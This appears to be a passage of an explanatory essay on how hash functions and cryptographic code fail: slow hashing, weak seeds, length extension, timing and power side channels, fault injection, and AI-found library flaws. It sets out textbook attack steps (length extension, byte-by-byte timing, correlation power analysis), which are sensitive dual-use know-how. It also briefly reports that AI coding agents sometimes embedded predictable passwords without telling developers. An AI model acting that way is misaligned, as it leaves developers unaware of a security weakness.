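*When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite mistake by concluding that language models are poor at cracking passwords. The three models it tested found fewer than 1.5% of passwords within ten guesses, but they were very small and had no training on passwords, and the 20,000 users were invented. The paper also gives two scores for its rule-based method, 21.9% and 33.1%.

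### Salts and slow hashing

A website can't make its users choose unpredictable passwords, but it can make each guess take more computation. It starts by hashing each password together with a salt, a random value that is different for each account. The site stores the salt unencrypted beside the digest.

Without salts, a thief hashes each guess once and compares the digest with every digest in the stolen table. The thief can also prepare a table of digests before the theft. With salts, the same password has a different digest for each account, so the thief has to repeat the work for each one. Salts don't make it harder to attack a single account.

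The site can protect single accounts by replacing SHA-256 with a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt, which repeats its main calculation as many times as the site chooses. The forum post *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025) reports about 9,900 guesses a second per card with 1,024 repetitions. That is about 2.7 million times slower than SHA-256, a slowdown equivalent to adding 21 bits to every password. A user who logs in waits only a fraction of a second.

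The table shows how long one card needs to try a list of a billion passwords.

| How the site stores passwords | One account | All of 10 million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 without salts | 0.04 seconds | 0.04 seconds, plus time to compare |
| SHA-256 with salts | 0.04 seconds | 4.3 days |
| bcrypt with salts | 28 hours | 32,000 years |

An attacker might still gain a large advantage by building special chips. Bitcoin mining machines, for example, use less than a thousandth of the energy per hash that a graphics card does. Argon2, which won an international password-hashing competition in 2015, reduces this advantage by requiring a lot of memory. It fills a block of memory with data, and each new piece depends on earlier pieces from different parts of the block. An attacker who stores less has to recompute the missing pieces repeatedly.

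One standard setting of Argon2 uses 64 mebibytes of memory for each guess and passes over it three times. An RTX 5090 can hold only about 500 guesses in memory at once, and its memory bandwidth limits it to roughly 4,500 guesses a second. A custom chip would need as much memory for each guess, and memory costs about the same for everyone.

Chips built for AI have no special advantage at cracking passwords either. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the RTX 5090 outperformed two much more expensive data-centre chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X.

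AI models help an attacker most against slow hash functions, because the attacker can test fewer guesses and gains more from good ones. *Improving Password Guessing via Representation Learning* (2019) found that learned models could produce guesses as fast as a graphics card could test them with bcrypt, but not with fast hash functions. Plain SHA-256 is fast, so an attacker may do better with billions of quickly generated guesses than with a few well-chosen ones.

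Slow hashing also can't protect a password among the first few guesses. Trying 100 passwords on each of 10 million accounts takes a billion guesses, or 28 hours with bcrypt on one card. If the attacker had personal details for every user and PassLLM's success rates held, the attack would crack 1.2 to 3.2 million accounts. Collecting the details and generating the guesses would probably take longer than the hashing.

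### Keys with too little randomness

A key can look like 256 random bits and still be easy to guess. Computers usually produce keys with a pseudorandom number generator, which expands a short starting value, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers. The same seed always gives the same stream, so a 32-bit seed allows only 2^32 possible keys, or about 4.3 billion, however long each key is. Hashing the seed with SHA-256 adds no randomness, and an RTX 5090 could compute all the possible digests in 0.16 seconds.

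Thieves exploited this flaw in 2023 to steal from Bitcoin users. The program Libbitcoin Explorer had a command for creating the secret from which a wallet derives its keys. *Milk Sad Disclosure*, by the security company Distrust, gives an example in which the user requests 256 bits, but explains that the program seeded its generator, the Mersenne Twister, with 32 bits of the system time. This limited the randomness to 32 bits whatever the user requested, according to *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

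Checking one wallet takes much more work than computing one hash, but 2^32 wallets are still few enough to search. No BS Bitcoin's *Milk Sad* (2023) quotes the disclosure's estimate that a good gaming PC could check them all in less than a day, and an estimate that $900,000 was stolen. The name "Milk Sad" comes from the first two words of the recovery phrase that the program produced when the clock read zero. The developers maintained that their documentation had warned against using the command this way.

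A larger theft followed in July 2026. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reports that the COLDCARD Mk3, a device for storing Bitcoin keys, had been creating wallets with too little randomness since a software update in March 2021. Estimated losses had passed 1,000 bitcoins by the end of the month. The manufacturer exempted users who had added enough randomness of their own, for instance by privately rolling a die 50 times. Fifty rolls provide about 129 bits, which is plenty even if the device contributes nothing.

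Language models are weak random number generators too. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` 18 times. A random password of that length and character set would have about 98 bits of entropy. Irregular estimates 27 bits for the model's passwords, based on how often each character appeared in each position. That estimate is too high, because guessing the repeated password would succeed 36% of the time.

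Irregular also found that AI coding agents sometimes put such passwords into software without telling the developer. Agents can easily avoid this by calling the operating system's secure random generator, and some already did so in most of the tests. Until they all do, an attacker who suspects that a particular model wrote a program can generate passwords with the same model and try those first.

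### Length extension

Programmers can also make a system insecure by using SHA-256 for a job it doesn't suit. Suppose a website wants to give a user a link to one file and prevent the user from changing the link. It hashes a secret key followed by the request and adds the digest to the link as a token. When someone uses the link, the site recomputes the digest and compares it with the token. Forging a token seems to require the key.

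But the digest is also the running value that SHA-256 holds after the last block, and anyone can continue the computation from there. Suppose the key is 16 bytes long and the request is `?file=report.pdf`, which is also 16 bytes.

1. The site hashes these 32 bytes. SHA-256 adds 32 bytes of padding to fill one block, and the token is the running value after that block.
2. The attacker sets the running value to the token and processes one more block, which contains `&role=admin` and the padding for a 75-byte message.
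3. The result is the correct digest of the key, the original request, the first padding and `&role=admin`. The attacker sends everything after the key, with the result as the new token.
4. The site puts its key in front, computes the same digest and accepts the request.

This is called a length-extension attack. It takes a single use of the compression function and gives the attacker no preimage, collision or information about the key. The attacker needs to know the key's length, but can try the likely ones.

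Rizzo (2009), in *MD5 hash extension attack breaks API authentication of Flickr and others*, announced that attackers could use length extension to forge requests to the photo site Flickr and other services. *Length-extension attacks are still a thing* (2025) demonstrated the attack with SHA-256 against the method used by BunnyCDN, a service that delivers files for websites. BunnyCDN's engineers were working on a fix when the article appeared.

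The attack works on any hash function that reveals its full running value. The SANS Internet Storm Center lists MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-512 among those affected, but not SHA-3, which hides part of its running value. *How did length extension attacks made it into SHA-2?* notes that shortened versions of SHA-2 are an exception. SHA-384, for example, outputs only 384 bits of a 512-bit running value, so the attacker would have to guess the other 128.

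### How HMAC prevents it

The standard solution is HMAC, which hashes twice and uses the key both times:

HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

Here ‖ means "followed by" and ⊕ is XOR. K is the key, padded with zeros to 64 bytes. XORing K with ipad and opad, two fixed 64-byte patterns, produces two different keys. The inner hash processes the message, and the outer hash processes the 32-byte result.

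An attacker needs the inner digest to extend the message, but the site reveals only the outer one. Extending the outer digest doesn't help, because the site always computes tokens from an outer input of exactly 96 bytes (a 64-byte key and a 32-byte digest), and the extended input would be longer.

HMAC adds only a few calls to the compression function, however long the message is. Cryptographers have also proved it secure under assumptions about the compression function that don't include collision resistance. Putting the key after the message would also stop length extension, but a collision between two suitable messages could let an attacker reuse one message's token for the other.

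HMAC can't make up for a guessable key. If a programmer uses an ordinary word as the key, anyone who sees one message and its token can test a whole dictionary in a fraction of a second.

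## Side channels and faulty implementations

HMAC with a strong random key can still fail if the program that checks the tokens leaks information about how it reached its answer. Estimates such as 2^128 and 2^256 assume that an attacker sees only a function's inputs and outputs. A real device also takes time, draws power and runs code that people wrote, and the definition of SHA-256 covers none of this. Cryptographers use the term "side channel" for information that escapes from a device while it computes.

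### Guessing one byte at a time

Suppose a server accepts any request that carries the right 16-byte token. An attacker without the key faces 256^16 = 2^128 possible tokens. The server computes the right token and compares it with the submitted token byte by byte. The comparison stops at the first difference to save time, as many ordinary comparison routines do. For a token that begins with the bytes 122 and 49, the attack goes as follows.

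1. The attacker submits tokens that begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The server takes slightly longer to reject the one that begins with 122, because it also has to check the second byte.
2. The attacker keeps 122 and tries values for the second byte until 49 causes another small delay.
3. The attacker continues in this way until the server accepts the token.

This takes at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 guesses, because the attacker can tell from the delay when each byte is right.

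Comparing one extra byte may take only a nanosecond, and network delays vary by far more than that. But averaging n measurements reduces random variation by a factor of √n. If single measurements vary by about 100 nanoseconds, repeating each guess a million times reduces the variation to 0.1 nanoseconds. Trying all 256 values for each byte of a 16-byte HMAC value then takes about four billion requests, or 47 days at 1,000 requests a second. In 2007 hackers used a similar timing leak to load old software onto Microsoft's Xbox 360 console, which compared a 16-byte HMAC value one byte at a time.

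Programmers prevent the attack with constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. To compare tokens this way, the server XORs every pair of bytes, combines the results, and checks the combined result once at the end. An attacker who could time the comparison perfectly would still learn nothing about where the tokens differ.

### What a chip gives away

Programs also leak secrets through timing when a secret value determines which instruction runs next or which memory address the program reads. Fast AES software often implements the S-box as a lookup table, and the time each lookup takes can reveal key bytes. SHA-256 uses only additions, rotations and bitwise operations, which take the same time for all values on most processors, so an ordinary SHA-256 program usually runs in constant time without special effort.

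Power use is harder to hide. A chip draws slightly more current when more of its bits change, and the changing current produces an electromagnetic field that a small probe nearby can pick up. In 1999, Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed how to statistically extract keys from such measurements.

HMAC is a possible target. Its key fills the first block of the inner hash, so SHA-256 starts on the message with a running value that is secret but always the same. The first step adds a message word, which the attacker knows, to a sum that depends only on that running value. The attacker can find the lowest byte of the secret sum like this:

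1. Record the power use while the device authenticates thousands of known messages.
2. For each of the 256 possible values of the byte, predict how many 1 bits the result would contain for each message.
3. Keep the value whose predictions match the recordings best.

Repeating this for the other bytes and the next few steps reveals the whole 256-bit running value. That takes roughly 256 × 32 = 8,192 sets of predictions instead of 2^256 guesses. The attacker can then use the same method on the outer hash and forge a token for any message without learning the key or inverting SHA-256.

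The attacker needs more recordings when the power use follows the predictions less closely. A common rule of thumb is about 28/ρ² recordings, where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual power use. A correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,800 recordings, and one of 0.01 requires about 280,000.

Many uses of SHA-256 involve no secret, so a side channel has nothing to reveal.

| Use of SHA-256 | Secret that could leak |
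|---|---|
| Checking a downloaded file | None |
| Mining Bitcoin | None |
| Authenticating messages with HMAC | The key |
| Deriving keys from a password or master key | The password or master key |
| Signing with SLH-DSA | The secret values behind future signatures |

### Splitting secrets into shares

The main defence against power analysis is masking, which splits every secret value into random shares. To hide a bit b, the device draws a random bit m and works with m and b ⊕ m. These two shares differ if b is 1 and match if b is 0. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever b is, so the attacker has to measure both and combine the results.

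First-order masking splits a secret into two shares, and fifth-order masking splits it into six. An attacker who has to combine noisy measurements of two shares needs roughly the square of the number of recordings that would break an unprotected device. If 1,000 recordings break the unprotected device, two shares raise the number to about a million and three shares to about a billion. These estimates hold only if the measurements are noisy and the shares leak separately, and a small, quiet microcontroller may meet neither condition.

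SHA-256 is awkward to mask because it mixes bitwise operations with additions, a mixture that also hampers cryptanalysts. The bitwise operations need shares that combine by XOR, while the additions need shares that add up to the secret. The device therefore has to keep converting between the two, which takes a lot of computation.

### What machine learning adds

An attacker with a second copy of a device can record its leaks while it handles known data, train a neural network to predict an internal value from each recording, and then apply the network to recordings of the victim's device. Older statistical methods can do this too, but they usually need an expert to pick out the relevant moments in a recording. A neural network can find these moments itself, including combinations that reveal both shares of a masked value.

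In 2015 Richard Gilmore, Neil Hanley and Máire O'Neill used neural networks to attack a smart card running masked AES. From a single recording of the target card, one network identified the mask and another the key, both with high probability. The card's protection was fairly weak because it chose among only 16 sets of masks. The networks were also trained on recordings whose masks and keys were known.

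Later attacks did not need the masks. In 2021 Kalle Ngo, Elena Dubrova and colleagues attacked a first-order masked version of Saber, a lattice-based finalist in NIST's post-quantum competition, on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They trained a neural network to recover the secret message directly from power recordings. With 24 recordings, they recovered the session key and the long-term private key. They still needed a training device, physical access to the victim's chip and the ability to send it ciphertexts of their choice.

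Using more shares did not prevent attacks on this chip. In 2022 Dubrova, Ngo and colleagues attacked versions of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, with up to fifth-order masking. They trained a network for each order, starting from a copy of the network for the order below. The networks recovered each message bit with a probability above 99%. At 99% per bit, all 256 bits would be right only 8% of the time, but at 99.9% this rises to 77%. An attacker can often improve these odds by repeating the measurement.

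Defenders have to protect ML-KEM's comparison step as well as its arithmetic. After decrypting a message, the device encrypts the result again and compares the new ciphertext with the one it received. This comparison can leak information, like the one in the token example. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) cites both the fifth-order attack and attacks on masked versions of the comparison.

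Public recordings make this kind of research easier. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) uses electromagnetic recordings from a Cortex-M4 running three versions of ML-KEM, one of them masked. The recordings cover one of the 128 small multiplications that involve the private key. Each multiplication uses only two of the key's numbers, each with 3,329 possible values, so an attacker can test about 11 million pairs instead of guessing the whole key.

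A more intelligent attacker can learn more from each recording, but only if the recording contains some information about the secret. Better models mainly reduce the number of recordings and the expertise an attack requires. The published attacks used chips on laboratory boards, where recordings have unusually little noise. Recordings from a phone or a busy server are noisier, and the attacker may not be able to get near the device.

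### Causing errors on purpose

An attacker with physical access can also disrupt a computation, for instance with an electromagnetic pulse, and learn from the faulty result. Hash functions are useful targets because many schemes use them to generate secret values. In one set of experiments on Cortex-M microcontrollers, pulses made the main loop of Keccak stop early in up to 89.5% of attempts. The poorly scrambled output made secrets predictable, and complete attacks on the official code of Kyber and Dilithium, the predecessor of ML-DSA, succeeded up to 55.1% of the time.

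Defences against one weakness can create another. Deterministic signature schemes compute the secret number for each signature from the key and message, so a bad random number generator can't compromise them. But Preuß Mattsson (2022), in *Deterministic ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures with Additional Randomness*, warns that determinism can expose them to side-channel and fault attacks, and recommends adding some randomness back. This helps only partly, since Jendral, Preuß Mattsson and Dubrova (2024), in *A Single-Trace Fault Injection Attack on Hedged Module Lattice Digital Signature Algorithm*, attacked a version of ML-DSA that included such randomness.

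### The bug in SHA-3's own code

Programming errors can defeat a hash function without any probe. For more than a decade, the SHA-3 code published by the function's designers contained a flaw that let attackers produce preimages and collisions. Python and PHP had both copied the code. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-37454* (2022) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

A program can feed SHA-3 a long message in several pieces. The code stored any incomplete block, then added the length of the next piece to the number of bytes already stored to check whether the total would fit in the block. It kept this sum in a 32-bit variable, which returns to 0 at 4,294,967,296. If one byte was stored and the next piece was 4,294,967,295 bytes long, the sum came to 0, so the check passed and the code wrote far beyond the end of the block.

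The overflow let message data into the part of SHA-3's state that should stay hidden. An attacker who controls the whole state can start from a chosen digest and run the scrambling backwards to find a message that produces it. That message is a preimage only for programs with the bug, since a correct program would compute a different digest. An attacker could also prepare a file that took over the computer hashing it.

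Years of cryptanalysis did not reveal this flaw, because cryptanalysts study the mathematical definition of SHA-3. In *CVE-2022-37454*, Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, explains how a tool called KLEE found it. KLEE treats a program's input as unknown and uses a solver to look for values that cause an error. This takes far less ingenuity than a mathematical attack on SHA-3, which nobody has found.

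### What AI has found in cryptographic libraries

AI systems have found many errors in the code that implements cryptography. Some of the best-documented are in OpenSSL, a library that protects much of the internet's traffic. The table lists several OpenSSL security releases. AISLE is a company that uses AI to search for flaws.

| Release | Flaws fixed | Severity | Credited to AI companies or their tools |
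|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | At least 2 moderate | 3 to AISLE |
| January 2026 | 12 | 1 high, 1 moderate, 10 low | 12 to AISLE |
| April 2026 | 7 | AISLE's 5 all low | 5 to AISLE, one also to Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 18 | 1 high, 5 moderate, 12 low | 8 to Anthropic or Claude, 2 to AISLE |
| December 2026 | 16 | 3 moderate, 13 low | Not reported |

The September and April figures come from the company's own account, Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) confirms AISLE's part in January, though someone else had independently reported one of the twelve flaws. The June figures come from the maintainers' advisory (OpenSSL, 2026), and the December figures from Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). An advisory names the people who reported a flaw and their employers, so it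 doesn't always show how much of the work an AI did. AISLE's account is clearer about the AI's role, and Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the company's claim of credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws given 2025 identification numbers.

Most of these errors are mistakes in handling memory, and many could only crash a program. Some had survived for over 25 years. A few defeated the cryptography itself:

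- OpenSSL's command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a longer file with certain signature methods and reported success. Anyone could then change the rest, and the same tool would still accept the signature.
- A file that stores certificates and private keys could tell OpenSSL to check it with an HMAC key of just one byte. An attacker's forged file would pass with a probability of 1 in 256, although HMAC itself was sound.
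- OpenSSL accepted an empty message in one encryption mode if its authentication tag was all zeros, whatever the key.

AI also found a far more dangerous flaw in wolfSSL, a library common in small devices. The signature on a website's certificate normally covers a digest of the certificate's contents. wolfSSL failed to check that two verification settings matched. When they didn't, it skipped the hashing step and accepted an empty digest, so the signature no longer depended on the certificate's contents. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built an attack that could forge certificates for a fake bank or email site.

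The maintainers rated the flaw critical and released a patch 13 days after receiving the report, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 out of 10 and includes an April 2026 assessment that found no exploitation. The attack did not require a weakness in SHA-256 or the signature method.

Botan, another library, had a similar flaw. To decide whether a certificate was in its trusted collection, it looked only for one with the same name and, in some cases, the same identifier, both of which an attacker can copy. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) also scores this flaw at 9.3.

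Reading code can also reveal side channels, without any measuring equipment. Fort reports that in 2025 AISLE's system found a timing leak in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a Chinese elliptic-curve standard. In April 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported that OpenSSL's error codes could, in unusual applications, help an attacker decrypt messages. OpenSSL knew of no application that exposed this leak and rated it low severity.

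Another way to search is to compare programs that should behave alike. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that gives different libraries the same inputs and investigates any disagreement. The system then looks for applications that depend on the faulty library, so one discovery can lead to many others. The method uncovered more than 100 vulnerabilities, including a critical one in a library that billions of devices use.

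The number of reported flaws is an imperfect measure of danger. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, found that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But according to VulnCheck, a security company, Anthropic later acknowledged that Claude had rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. More people are also searching for flaws. Epoch AI attributes some, but not necessarily all, of a sharp rise in published flaws at 21 organisations to easier discovery.

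### Repairing code and proving it correct

Defenders can use the same tools, and unlike attackers, they can change the code. AISLE's system wrote the accepted fixes for 10 of the 20 OpenSSL flaws it found, and the maintainers now run it on proposed changes before release. OpenAI has tried this on a larger scale with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a single run costing $1.2 million produced the attacks and a patch for every flaw they used.

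People still have to check reports, approve patches and install them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or 12%. Until users install a patch, it can help attackers by showing them where the error was.

AI can add errors as well as remove them. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested Python cryptographic code written by language models and often found exploitable flaws. Asking the models for secure code reduced some kinds of error but did not reliably eliminate them.

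Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than searching for bugs. Programmers write a precise specification and a computer-checked proof that the code follows it for every possible input. Such a proof would have caught the SHA-3 overflow, because it covers four-gigabyte inputs as well as short ones. After the flaw became known, Python replaced its built-in hash functions with code from HACL*, a verified library. The library's proofs show that its code gives correct results, is memory-safe, and has no branches or memory lookups that depend on secrets.

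A proof about source code doesn't cover what the compiler or processor does with it. In 2024 Antoon Purnal showed that some versions of the compiler Clang turned constant-time ML-KEM code into machine code with a branch that depended on secret data, and exploited the branch to recover a private key in under ten minutes. The Hertzbleed attack of 2022 works even when the machine code is constant-time. Some processors slow down when they use more power, so secret data can still affect the running time. The researchers used this to extract keys remotely from two implementations of SIKE.

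Verification has long been rare because writing the proofs takes experts a lot of time. AI systems that can write proofs for a checker such as Lean could greatly reduce that time, and the checker would reject any faulty proof. People would still have to make sure the specification is correct.

### How deployed systems fail

Attackers break real systems far more often through the code around the mathematics than through the mathematics itself. In 2014 David Lazar and colleagues studied 269 vulnerabilities that a public database had classed as cryptographic. They found 17% in cryptographic libraries and the other 83% in applications that used the libraries wrongly. In 2021 Jenny Blessing and colleagues examined the libraries and classed 37% of their vulnerabilities as memory errors and 27% as cryptographic. These percentages cover known flaws, not break-ins or attacks that remain secret. The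 Flame malware exploited a broken hash function, but it also needed a server that Microsoft had overlooked.

Finding an error in code also costs much less than improving a mathematical attack. Anthropic's work on seven-round AES cost about $100,000 in model use and doesn't threaten anyone's data. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash machines remotely. Based on the cost OpenAI reported, each working attack on Linux cost about $1,300. An attacker who takes control of a computer this way can read passwords and keys from its memory before the computer hashes them.

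*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026) concluded that language models could find flaws in implementations but couldn't attack the algorithms. Within months, the results on HAWK and reduced AES made the second claim outdated. Part of the evidence for that claim was that language models can't compute an MD5 digest by predicting text, which hardly matters when a model can run the MD5 program.

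Implementation errors and attacks on SHA-256 itself differ in scale. An error in wolfSSL affects only the devices that use wolfSSL, and one patch removes it. A practical attack on SHA-256 would affect every correct implementation, and the only remedy would be to replace the function everywhere. But many small devices never receive updates, so a flaw in their code can remain for the life of the device.
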